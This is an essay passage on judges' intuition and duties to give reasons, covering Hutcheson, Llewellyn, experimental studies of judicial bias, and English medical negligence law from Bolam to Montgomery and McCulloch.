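Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, made the best-known admission that a judge relies on hunches. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, he wrote that he decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In a hard case, he studied everything both sides had submitted, thought it over, and then brooded until he had a hunch, a flash of understanding that connected the question to the decision. As a young lawyer, he had heard an older judge say much the same from the bench and had taken it for a poor joke.

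Hutcheson distinguished a judge's decision from the opinion that explains or excuses it, which he called the apologia. In his account, a judge first feels which result is right, then searches the law for a category that will support it, because a judge must at least appear reasonable. The opinion therefore gives reasons that justify the decision, but the reasons that led the judge to it lie somewhere in the hunch.

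In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or only a mechanical advance. Hutcheson told them that he would wait to see whether his mind gave an "answering flash". It did, so he ruled that the device was an invention. He then wrote an opinion that contained so much legal argument that it satisfied even the lawyer who had listened impatiently to his talk of hunches.

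In the patent case, Hutcheson's only test was the flash itself, but in ship collisions he also replayed the event in his mind. Each crew swore to its own ship's innocence, and he had found that the shrewdest liars often made the most plausible witnesses. He therefore pictured each ship where its own witnesses had put it and looked for the point at which the story broke down. When a hunch came, he rearranged the scene to fit it and replayed the collision to see whether it worked. A judge could write down most of that reasoning, because the judge knows how he tested the hunch.

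Hutcheson also knew judges who made the soundest decisions and wrote the dullest opinions. Higher courts hardly ever upheld their decisions for the reasons the judges had given. When other judges reach the same result for different reasons, that is some evidence that the decision was sound, but appeal courts uphold most decisions anyway. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, cite a reversal rate of 16 per cent for appeals from federal trial courts in 1990.

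In *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, Ralli (2025) reports that Hutcheson said in 1961 he had never meant that judges could ignore precedents to reach a result they thought just. Readers had often taken him to mean that judges decide by feeling and use the law only for show. The lawyer Jerome Frank, who admired Hutcheson's article, had already warned in 1930 against reading it too literally. He pointed out that legal rules suggest hunches to judges and also help judges check them. If so, decision and apologia are less distinct than Hutcheson made them. For example, a judge who has read hundreds of patent rulings may have a hunch because of a rule and then cite that rule in the opinion, in which case the stated reason would be one of the actual reasons for the decision.

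### Holmes and Stewart

Hutcheson borrowed a good deal from Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. Holmes dissented, and in his dissent he made the remark mentioned earlier, that general propositions do not decide concrete cases. He said the decision would depend on "a judgment or intuition more subtle than any articulate major premise". An articulate major premise here is a stated general rule from which a judge could deduce the answer.

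Lawyers less often quote his next sentence, in which Holmes said that accepting the proposition he had just stated, that a constitution is not meant to embody a particular economic theory, would carry the court far toward the answer. So he thought that stated principles could go a long way toward deciding a case. He also did not assume that whatever else influenced the decision was wisdom. *The Role of Intuition in Judicial Decisionmaking* (Wright, 2006) quotes an earlier passage in which Holmes listed the influences that had shaped the common law, including both judges' intuitions of public policy and the prejudices they share with other people.

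Justice Potter Stewart went further in 1964, in *Jacobellis v Ohio*. The Supreme Court overturned a cinema manager's conviction in Ohio for showing a French film, and Stewart agreed with the result. He thought the Constitution allowed states to ban only hard-core pornography. He declined to define the term and said that perhaps he could never do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, adding that this film was not hard-core pornography.

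Stewart was describing a limit on what he could put into words. His reason would have meant something to someone watching the film beside him, but it gave a cinema manager little help in choosing next month's films. Wright argues that all judges depend on intuition, and that readers find the passage disturbing because Stewart offered nothing else. Stewart did not show that he had weighed the evidence or the other side's arguments, though Wright thinks he could have pointed to particular features of the film if pressed.

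Later events support Wright's view. In *Ginzburg v United States*, two years after *Jacobellis*, Stewart quoted a description of hard-core pornography written by government lawyers and said this was the kind of material he had in mind. The Supreme Court has since adopted a test with several parts, including whether the material is patently offensive by community standards and whether it lacks serious value. Judges still have to decide what is patently offensive, but lawyers can now argue about each part of the test separately, which they could not do with "I know it when I see it".

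### Llewellyn's situation sense

Karl Llewellyn, a law professor who led the drafting of America's Uniform Commercial Code, thought that judges' trained intuition was more orderly than Hutcheson had suggested. He wanted to explain why lawyers could predict the outcome of appeals so well when the rules left judges so much room. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he attributed this predictability to judges' shared "situation sense", a trained feel for the type of situation a case presents and what it calls for.

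Rohan's article *The Common Law Tradition* (1963), named after Llewellyn's book, describes how this is supposed to work. The judge ignores what Llewellyn called the "fireside equities", such as the fact that the plaintiff is a widow and the defendant a railway. The judge then identifies the general type of problem, works out a sensible solution for that type, and states it as a rule that will settle most later cases easily.

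One of Llewellyn's examples was *Legniti v Mechanics & Metals National Bank*, a 1921 New York case about a spoken agreement to buy £20,000 by cable transfer within four months. A statute required such contracts to be in writing, but the court enforced the agreement. Llewellyn approved, because people normally made these deals by word of mouth and would have suffered much inconvenience if the court had refused to enforce them. He also observed that the judges had not known this until they read the lawyers' written arguments, so the knowledge behind the decision was on paper before any judge had it.

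Llewellyn thought the decision in *Whiting v Hudson Trust Co.* was wrong. A man who was trustee of two estates had stolen from both, and took money from the second to repay the first. The second estate sued the bank that held its account. The court ruled for the bank because the account was labelled only "special", which would not alert bank staff as the word "trustee" would. The ruling suited banking practice, as the *Legniti* decision had, but Llewellyn argued that banks were in the best position to watch such accounts and could insure against the losses.

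Rohan complained that Llewellyn gave no method for telling when a custom should prevail and when it should give way. Judge Charles Clark and David Trubek were harsher, writing that there are no "immanent laws, easily grasped" in the facts, and that a judge who believes in them may forget having made a choice. Judge Henry Friendly remarked that one judge often considers nonsense what another regards as sense. Rohan added that the highest courts regularly decide cases by four votes to three, and doubted that any judge would expect situation sense to make judges agree more often.

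Llewellyn partly answered the charge that he was licensing judges to follow their own preferences. He wrote that situation sense is not a "gut-reaction", and that a judge who has nothing better must keep looking. Haseltine's *The Pursuit of Reckonability*, a practising lawyer's guide to the book, stresses that Llewellyn wanted judges to state openly what they thought the situation required, and to admit when they found it unclear. If a court says that banks can insure against dishonest trustees, the next bank can bring evidence that they cannot. But openness does not settle how much weight to give banking custom against the safety of estates, and on that point the critics seem right. Rohan thought Clark and Trubek were probably correct but had overstated their case.

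### Judges of law and judges of skating

At his Senate confirmation hearing in 2005, Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires, who apply rules made by others. Oldfather (2018), in *Aesthetic Judging*, suggests that legal judges are often more like figure skating judges. Skating judges score the manner of a performance, whereas in baseball only the runs count, however badly a team plays. Skating's rules use words such as "flow" and "artistry" because no wording could be detailed enough to settle each score. Newcomers learn what the words mean by watching hundreds or thousands of performances and seeing which ones experienced judges consider good.

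The comparison with skating judges suits phrases such as "patently offensive", whose meaning lawyers learn largely from decided cases. Oldfather acknowledges that it is also uncomfortable, because skating judges are not known for being unbiased. When nobody can fully state the criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell expert judgment from favouritism. Oldfather answers that both systems must rely on long training in shared norms and on safeguards such as conflict-of-interest rules.

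After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, skating officials replaced the old marks out of six with separate scores for each jump, spin and other element. The new system still depends on trained judgment, but the separate scores make it easier to see where one judge differed from the others. Long training could pass on a shared prejudice as efficiently as a shared skill, so agreement among people who learned from the same teachers does not show that they are right.

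### Does training protect judges from political bias?

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether legal experience makes judges resistant to political bias. They asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two invented cases.

In one case, the law forbade people to leave "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large plastic water dispensers in the desert near the Mexican border, intending to come back and refill them. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The others read that the defendants were construction workers who had left it to drink while building a fence to keep such people out. The defendants' identity should not affect whether a reusable water dispenser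 is junk.

The participants then answered questions about their values, such as whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. The researchers asked these questions after the cases to avoid putting people in a political frame of mind.

Among members of the public, rulings varied with the person's values and with who the defendants were. The differences were smaller in the second case, which concerned an officer who might have broken the law by alerting a centre that either supported or opposed abortion rights. Kahan and colleagues report that 52 per cent of people with egalitarian and individualist values found a violation when the centre supported abortion rights, and 60 per cent when it opposed them. Law students showed only modestly less bias than the public. The rulings of judges and lawyers did not vary with their values, even though the judges disagreed along the usual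 political lines about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that situation sense kept the judges' attention on the legally relevant features of the case. This is the best evidence that Llewellyn was describing something real. The judges had political feelings, and the contrast with law students suggests that experience contributed something that early legal training did not.

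The study supports only part of his theory, though. The researchers designed the cases so that politics had no legitimate bearing on the answer, while Llewellyn's critics worried about cases like *Whiting*, in which the judge has to choose between competing goals. The study also measured rulings, not written reasons, so it cannot show whether the judges could have said what guided them.

Another experiment shows how hard it can be to separate legally relevant facts from those that only arouse sympathy. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found in 2015 that bankruptcy judges were less willing to cancel a student's credit-card debt if she had spent the money on a spring-break holiday than if she had spent it on visiting her mother, who had cancer, and buying her medicine. The researchers concluded that sympathy had influenced the judges. Kahan and colleagues replied that the purpose of the spending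 was legally relevant, because the judges had to decide whether the student had meant to defraud the lender.

### Where judges' intuition fails

Guthrie and colleagues think that judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it with deliberate reasoning. To test this, they gave a group of Florida trial judges three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69 per cent of the 252 judges who answered all three questions said ten. On average, the judges who said ten cents expected 91 per cent of their colleagues to answer correctly, while those who got it right expected only 65 per cent to. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, which was about as good as students at selective universities and, as Kahan and colleagues point out,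 well above the general public.

Bat-and-ball puzzles reveal little about situation sense, because judges don't train on them. Two experiments on damages are closer to judges' actual work. In the first, judges considered a case in which a driver's negligence had cost a schoolteacher his right arm, and some were told that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement meeting. In the second, which used similar facts, some judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court, and nearly all of them saw that the request had no merit. Both figures influenced the awards, though neither was relevant to their size.

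| Experiment | What the judges had heard | Judges | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand | The plaintiff wanted "a significant monetary payment" | 37 | $808,000 |
| Settlement demand | The plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 |
| Request to dismiss | No request | 66 | $1,249,000 |
| Request to dismiss | The case was worth less than the $75,000 minimum | 50 | $882,000 |

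Psychologists call this effect anchoring. If the judges had written opinions, they would presumably have cited the lost arm and the teacher's age, and hardly any would have mentioned a number they knew they should ignore. Their reasons would have been relevant and sincere but would have left out something that influenced the award.

A third problem tested how judges handle statistics. A barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90 per cent of those fall, while only 1 per cent of properly secured barrels do. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness had caused the accident. Of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those would fall. Of the other 99,900, 999 would fall. The probability of carelessness is therefore:

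$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 0.083$$

About 40 per cent of the judges correctly chose the lowest range, from 0 to 25 per cent. A similar number chose the highest, above 75 per cent, apparently because they confused the chance that a barrel falls if a worker is careless with the chance that a worker was careless if a barrel falls. The judges did better than doctors, fewer than 20 per cent of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

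These findings are compatible with those of Kahan and colleagues if judges, like the other professionals discussed earlier, are skilled at only some parts of their work. Lawyers quickly object to a strained reading of a statute, but judges get no comparable feedback on how much money to award for a lost arm. So a judge's hunch about what "junk" means probably deserves more trust than the same judge's hunch about a sum of money. In a wider review of the research, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) found that several influences outside the law affect rulings, including the demographic characteristics of judges and the people before them.

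### What courts ask of written reasons

In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the English Court of Appeal considered how much of their reasoning judges must write down. Three losing parties had complained that the trial judges had not explained their decisions properly. The court held that a judgment must show the parties and an appeal court why the judge reached the decision. The judge must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them, but need not identify every factor that carried weight in assessing the evidence. If the case depended on which witness to believe, it may be enough to say that one of them clearly remembered events better.

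The court dismissed all three appeals, although it found that each judgment had left some uncertainty about the reasons. Someone who knew the evidence and arguments from the trial could work out why the judge had ruled that way. The standard therefore assumes an informed reader, and an outsider might be unable to follow the same judgment.

The court also said that a trial judge whose reasons were too thin could be asked to add to them. This can save the parties the cost of a new trial, but it relies on the judge to remember what was decisive and not to invent better reasons. The Supreme Court was worried about that kind of invention in the Dover planning case.

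*South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) set a similar standard for planning decisions. Linda Porter, a Romany Gypsy in poor health, had lived for years in a mobile home on protected land without permission. A planning inspector gave her permission to stay. The Court of Appeal cancelled it, partly because it thought the inspector's reasons inadequate, but the House of Lords restored it. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must enable the reader to understand what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration. Anyone who challenges them must also show that their inadequacy caused real and substantial prejudice.

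Neither court required a record of the decision-maker's thoughts, so a judge could meet both standards while leaving out most of the brooding that Hutcheson described. But omitting a main ground of the decision, or substituting a false one, would mislead the people the reasons are for.

### Reasons as commitments

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Giving Reasons* (1995) why even an incomplete reason can constrain the person who gives it. A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so someone who gives one is committed, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases the same way when the reason covers them.

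Suppose the judge in the water dispenser example rules that the aid workers did not leave junk, because people who intend to come back for a useful object have not thrown it away. That reason also applies to the construction workers. If they appear in court later, the judge must either rule for them too or find a relevant difference between the cases. This is true even if sympathy for migrants produced the first ruling and the judge thought of the reason afterwards. The construction workers' lawyers can argue from the written opinion without knowing what the judge felt.

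Schauer allowed that other considerations can outweigh a judge's commitment to a stated reason, and a clever judge can often find a way to distinguish a new case. But a judge with a sound feel for one case may state a reason that is too broad, and later courts may then apply it where it does harm. This is a particular danger with Hutcheson's sound judges who explained themselves badly, because later judges have to work from the explanation.

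### Opinions that "won't write"

Writing an opinion can also change the decision. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, reported in 1995 that it was not unusual for judges to change their reasoning, or even the result, partway through drafting because an opinion "just won't write". In an interview that Ralli quotes, Justice Anthony Kennedy said that judges make quick judgments as everyone does, but must then put the reason into words and see whether it is logical, fair and in accordance with the law. If it is not, they have to start again.

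In *United States v Reyes* (1996), also quoted by Ralli, a federal appeals court wrote at some length about a question it thought had an obvious answer. The judges said that in such cases it is often better just to announce the conclusion, but that explaining it can be a useful check on an intuition that may be mistaken. If these accounts are accurate, Hutcheson's picture needs correcting, because an apologia that can overturn the decision is part of how the judge decides.

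The evidence for this is mostly judges' own recollections, and people often misjudge what caused their decisions. When a judge cannot write an opinion that supports a hunch, no one knows how often the hunch was wrong and how often it was good but hard to put into words. Guthrie and colleagues recommend written opinions, along with more time, training and checklists, to reduce intuitive errors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making*. It is plausible that writing an opinion would help with the barrel problem, where setting out the steps might reveal the mistake. This is less plausible for the settlement demand, because a judge could write several good paragraphs about the lost arm without noticing the effect of the $10 million.

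A skilled writer can also make a weak decision pass the test. Llewellyn thought that in any appeal worth bringing, a competent lawyer on either side could build a technically perfect case from the authorities. If so, a judge who writes an opinion easily has shown only that the result is one of those the law can support. Failing to write one is more informative, because it means a trained person who wanted to justify the result could not.

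### Whether the law ever wanted the whole story

American law largely shields judges from questions about how they reached their decisions. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had decided the fees that market agents could charge. The Court compared him to a judge, whom nobody may examine in that way. Courts that wanted a full account of how judges think could have asked them to make notes as they deliberated, or let the losing side question them afterwards, much as Klein's team questioned fire commanders.

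The duty to give reasons therefore requires judges to state their main grounds honestly, in enough detail for the losing side to understand the result and for another court to look for mistakes. It has never required them to record all their thinking. Some errors are easy to catch this way. If a judge writes that the warehouse was probably careless because 90 per cent of badly secured barrels fall, an appeal court can correct the error without knowing what else the judge was thinking.

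An appeal does not catch an influence that the judge never noticed. An appeal court reading one of the large awards for the teacher's arm would see a serious injury and a sum that some other judges might also have chosen. Guthrie and colleagues found the effect of the $10 million demand because they gave the same case to 75 judges and mentioned the demand to only half of them.

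## When courts defer to medical opinion: the Bolam and Bolitho tests

Judges in medical negligence cases have to assess the work of a doctor whose skills they lack, whereas appeal judges have had much the same training as the judges whose rulings they review. British courts have dealt with this mainly by asking what other doctors think of the doctor's work.

### The professional practice test

Under the professional practice test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. The Scottish version comes from *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), in which a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was injecting a patient. The court observed that diagnosis and treatment leave ample room for genuine differences of opinion. A doctor is therefore negligent only for "such failure as no doctor of ordinary skill would be guilty of" when acting with ordinary care.

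The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Part of the dispute was whether doctors should have warned him. Brooke (2015) describes the expert evidence in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*. The patient's expert said he always told patients what the treatment involved, including the possibility of broken bones. One of the hospital's experts said nothing about the risks unless patients asked, because he did not want to give a mentally ill person the chance to refuse the only helpful remedy. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent merely because others disagree. The jurors therefore did not have to choose between the experts, and they found for the hospital.

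The House of Lords applied the same rule to judges in the 1980s, in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*. Two consultants thought a patient might have tuberculosis or Hodgkin's disease, and Hodgkin's needed early treatment. They operated to take a biopsy without waiting for the tuberculosis test results, and the operation damaged a nerve. The patient had tuberculosis. Lord Scarman said that a court may prefer one body of medical opinion to another but cannot find negligence on that basis.

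The body of opinion can be small. Mulheron (2010), in *Trumping Bolam*, cites a case in which 11 specialist spinal surgeons were enough.

The rule is attractive because a judge who cannot diagnose tuberculosis is badly placed to choose between people who can. But it lets a profession set the standard for judging its own members. Fordham (1998), in *The Bolam Test Lives On*, objected that choosing between competing witnesses is one of a trial judge's main tasks in every other kind of case.

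### Patrick Bolitho

The leading case on the limits of this deference began in January 1984, when two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with croup. At about 12.40 one afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe. The ward sister called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, who said she would come but did not. Patrick soon seemed better, but at two o'clock he had another attack. Dr Horn asked a junior colleague to go, who apparently never got the message. Half an hour later Patrick's airway became blocked and his heart stopped. Staff revived him after about ten minutes, but he had severe brain damage and later died.

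The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have come or sent someone. Patrick's mother also had to prove that this failure had caused the harm. Both sides agreed that a tube in Patrick's windpipe before the last episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest, so her claim could succeed in either of two ways:

1. Dr Horn would have inserted a tube if she had come.
2. Dr Horn would not have inserted one, but a competent doctor would have had to.

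The trial judge, Mr Justice Hutchison, believed Dr Horn's evidence that she would not have used a tube, so only the second possibility remained. Five experts told him that any competent doctor would have inserted a tube after the second episode at the latest, because Patrick was heading for respiratory failure. Three disagreed. The principal witness among them, Dr Dinwiddie of Great Ormond Street Hospital, thought the symptoms did not suggest a progressive collapse. As Timms Law's *Bolitho Test* explains, he considered the risk of total respiratory failure too small to justify such an invasive procedure.

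Hutchison admitted that, as a layman, he found the argument for the tube appealing. But he thought acting on this feeling would mean substituting his own views for those of medical experts, and he ruled for the health authority. Fordham replied that Hutchison would not have been substituting his own views, since five experts had given him the view he found more logical.

When the case reached the House of Lords in 1997, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that judges do not have to accept an opinion just because distinguished doctors sincerely hold it. McNair and Scarman had called for a "responsible" or "respectable" body of opinion, and he took these words to mean that the opinion must have a logical basis. In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks of a treatment against its benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. But he said it would "very seldom be right" for a judge to find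 a competent expert's genuine view unreasonable. A judge could do so only if the opinion "cannot be logically supported at all".

Dr Dinwiddie's opinion easily passed the test, because inserting the tube would have meant anaesthetising a small child and putting him on a ventilator, which is uncomfortable and dangerous. Patrick's mother lost again, and the health authority paid nothing, although it had admitted a failure.

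In *Case analysis*, Jones (2002), an anaesthetist and barrister, found the result medically illogical. An experienced sister had twice called for help with a child at known risk of a blocked airway. Jones thought such children belonged in intensive care with a doctor at hand, and that the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for them. This seems a better question than the one the judges had to answer, because it concerns what the hospital actually did.

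### Reasons supplied by other doctors

Dr Horn did not see Patrick during either episode, so she never decided against inserting a tube. The judges examined Dr Dinwiddie's reasons for not inserting one, although no doctor had made that decision at the time. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, called this a question of "secondary negligence" because it concerns what should have happened if the doctor had first done what she should have.

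*Bolitho* is an extreme case, but expert witnesses in an ordinary negligence trial do something similar when they explain, often years later, why a competent doctor might have acted as the defendant did. They give justifying reasons, which may have nothing to do with the defendant's operative reasons.

In the Dover planning case, by contrast, the judges refused to let the council supply its reasons afterwards. The difference makes sense because the council owed the public an explanation, while a patient who sues for negligence wants compensation for harm that proper care would have avoided. If a competent doctor could properly have done the same thing, this doctor's own reasoning matters much less.

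The Court of Appeal extended this reasoning in *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council* (2000). Three children had died in a house fire because their parents could not open a bedroom window. The council had fitted window locks with removable keys, and the parents kept the keys downstairs. Building, a trade magazine, reports that a member of the housing staff had chosen the locks without consulting the fire service, the police or the British Standards. Most of the judges nevertheless ruled for the council, because many skilled designers chose similar locks to stop children falling out. According to the Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant*, they held that the council could rely on the *Bolam* test even though it had not gone through the reasoning that a qualified professional would.

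Lord Justice Sedley, who had earlier written that giving reasons concentrates the mind, dissented. He thought the council was negligent because nobody had compared the locks with handles that open at the press of a button. His argument is a strong criticism of the council's conduct, but if a careful designer would probably have chosen the same lock, the lack of care did not cause the deaths.

Under the Bolam test, a surgeon who stops an operation because something looks wrong, but can never say what, may have a good defence as long as other surgeons testify that they might reasonably have stopped too. A surgeon who explains the decision well but has no support from responsible colleagues is in a weaker position.

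However, the colleagues need evidence to assess, such as a scan or a recorded pulse. If the surgeon was responding to a colour or texture that nobody wrote down, stopping may look like a mistake from the notes. The test therefore protects unexplained judgments best when they agree with ordinary practice. It gives less protection to an expert who departs from it because of a cue that others would have missed, and it would be even harder to apply to a superhuman system with no peers.

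Defendants cannot always rely on others to explain their decisions. In a case involving an engineer, reported by Estates Gazette, the court said that once a claimant has shown there is a case to answer, the defendant usually has to produce evidence of what he did and why.

### When judges have rejected expert opinion

Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied partly on *Hucks v Cole*, a 1968 Court of Appeal decision that did not appear in the law reports until 1993. A doctor had given a patient on a maternity ward an antibiotic for septic spots on her skin. The spots had not healed by the end of the course, and the doctor knew they contained organisms that could cause a dangerous infection, but did not prescribe penicillin. The patient developed septicaemia.

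The court found the doctor negligent for not giving penicillin, even though several distinguished doctors said they would not have given it either. Lord Justice Sachs said that when doctors knowingly take even a small risk of grave danger, judges must examine their reasons very carefully, especially if the risk is cheap and easy to avoid. He found no proper basis for taking the risk in this case.

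Mulheron's survey of later cases includes others in which a clear precaution was available, and several in which judges thought that the defendant's experts had weighed the risks badly:

| Case | What the experts defended | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| *Marriott* (1999) | A GP left a man at home eight days after a head injury, although he had headaches and was lethargic | The possible harm was catastrophic and hospital tests were readily available |
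| *Reynolds* (2002) | Staff did not perform a vaginal examination on a pregnant woman with complications, for fear of infection | The risk of infection was extremely small |
| *Purver* (2007) | An obstetrician kept trying to pull a baby out after its heart rate fell, instead of performing a caesarean | A baby in this condition risks irreversible brain damage unless delivered within ten minutes |

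A judge could follow the reasoning in each of these cases without being able to practise medicine. Experts can supply the medical facts needed to compare a small risk of infection with the danger of missing a complication, and the comparison itself does not require clinical experience. In *Bolitho*, the experts disagreed about how ill the child was, and the precaution was itself dangerous, so it was much harder for a judge to find a mistake in either side's logic.

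Judges have also rejected opinions that were inconsistent or applied the wrong legal standard. Experts still apply the wrong standard. Bond Solon's *A Cautionary Tale* discusses *Tarrant v Monkhouse*, a 2025 High Court case about weight-loss surgery, as a warning that experts who are unfamiliar with the *Bolam* test can badly damage their credibility.

These cases show that Fordham was too gloomy in predicting that courts would hardly ever find a doctor negligent under the test. But Mulheron also lists 14 cases in which judges found that the doctors had weighed the risks and were not negligent. The lists are only examples, so they do not give a success rate. More recently, in *Paul v The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust*, the High Court rejected a claim about a hospital's treatment of a man with a serious heart condition. In an account of the case by the hospital trust's solicitors, Bolton (2026)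 concludes that guidelines inform clinical judgment but do not replace it.

A judge who rejects expert opinion has to explain why. In 2001 the Court of Appeal set aside a finding of negligence against a surgeon because the trial judge had not given a reasoned rebuttal of the experts' views. In *Burne v A* (2006), a GP had asked open questions about a child with a tube draining fluid from the brain. Specific questions about headaches and vomiting might have revealed that the tube was blocked. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the experts whether the GP's approach was logical. Judges therefore have to show their reasoning in more detail than the *Bolam* test requires of the doctors they judge.

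### Risks that matter to the patient

For many years British judges also let medical opinion decide which risks a doctor should mention. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and in 1999 she was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The baby's shoulders stuck, depriving him of oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

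Dr McLellan readily explained why she had not mentioned shoulder dystocia. She thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and that if she told diabetic women about shoulder dystocia they would all ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. Two experts supported her, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim.

The Supreme Court reversed their decision. The judges accepted that it takes medical skill to identify the risks of a treatment. But a patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, and may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. If professional opinion settled what doctors had to disclose, the law would approve differences in disclosure that reflected only how much respect each doctor thought patients were owed.

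Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore depends on more than its percentage chance of occurring. The Scottish judges had focused on the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby, but the emergency itself was far more likely and could be traumatic and dangerous for the mother.

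The judges also considered how much patients can take in. Doctors have to give a comprehensible explanation, and they do not fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely asking them to sign a form. They may withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but not merely to prevent a choice they think unwise. They need not discuss risks with a patient who does not want to hear about them, or delay urgent treatment for an unconscious patient.

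Some people feared that the new duty would take too much time and make the results of lawsuits harder to predict. The judges replied that doctors in other countries had managed, and they accepted some unpredictability in order to protect patients.

They drew heavily on *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and had not been told of a risk to the other. The High Court of Australia had held that doctors' standards do not generally determine what a patient should be told. It had also found a contradiction in the older English approach, which let medical opinion decide what doctors should disclose but required them to answer direct questions about risk truthfully. If medical opinion sets the standard, a patient's question should make no difference unless it changes that opinion.

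The Australian judges deferred less than the British, even on treatment. They said professional opinion would have "an influential, often a decisive, role", which left courts freer to disagree with it than *Bolitho* does. Most Australian states later restored a version of the professional practice test by statute, though not for warnings about risk.

### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable

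The *Montgomery* judges did not say who should decide whether an alternative treatment is reasonable. The Supreme Court answered this in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, but found no clear evidence of it. When she last saw him, he said he had no pain, so she neither prescribed nor mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home.

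The family's expert said doctors usually gave these drugs even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. The health board's expert saw no benefit in them except pain relief. The judges held that the professional practice test applied and that Dr Labinjoh had not been negligent.

They gave the example of an illness with ten possible treatments. If a doctor decides that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor need not mention those six. The doctor must still explain the risks and advantages of all four, including the three not recommended. If doing nothing is also reasonable, the doctor must include it among the options.

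McCulloch's family had argued that a judgment of "clinical suitability" contains values a patient might disagree with. They said that leaving this judgment to doctors would let them control the patient's choice, and that different doctors would offer different choices. The family wanted judges to decide what was reasonable, taking into account which treatments the patient would have considered important.

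The court answered that its approach was consistent with *Montgomery*, with a later Court of Appeal decision and with the views of medical bodies. It also thought that doctors should not have to describe treatments they considered clinically inappropriate, that longer lists might overwhelm patients, and that the family's rule would leave doctors unsure of their duties.

Legal scholars disagree about the result. Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, considers it defensible but criticises the court for ignoring academic work and foreign cases. In 2017, Singapore's highest court had read *Montgomery* as requiring doctors to mention alternatives that a reasonable patient would want to know about. Other writers Tan cites complain that lawyers must now judge risks from the patient's point of view and alternatives from the doctor's. Hobson, in *Still No(,)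 More Bolam Please*, raises practical, doctrinal and normative objections.

Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) replies that nobody can tell whether a treatment is reasonable without clinical knowledge. That is persuasive on the facts of *McCulloch*, where the experts disagreed about whether the drugs would do any good, but less so when a doctor rules out an operation because a small chance of success does not seem worth months of pain. Medical knowledge can establish the chance and the likely pain, but people with the same illness may reasonably disagree about whether one is worth the other, and a patient who never hears of the operation cannot ask the doctor to reconsider.

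## Claims of inexpressible expertise as a way to avoid accountability

In a negligence case, other doctors can usually explain why someone might have acted as the defendant did. Some experts have claimed instead that nobody could explain their judgments, and that nobody should ask them to. Their argument goes like this:

1. My judgment about this case is an expert one.
2. Nobody can put expert judgment into words.
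3. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
4. Therefore, I do not owe anyone reasons for my judgment.

The shield argument is that experts need not give reasons because their judgment cannot be put into words. It would protect a lazy diagnostician as well as a brilliant one, and it relies on an ambiguity in "cannot be put into words". Nobody can put *all* of an expert judgment into words, as the regress of rules shows, but a duty to give reasons has never required that. Experts would be excused if they could not put *any* of it into words, but most can. Interviewers got the neonatal nurses to name many of their cues, and since *Bolitho*, doctors who defend a colleague in court have had to show that their opinion has a logical basis.

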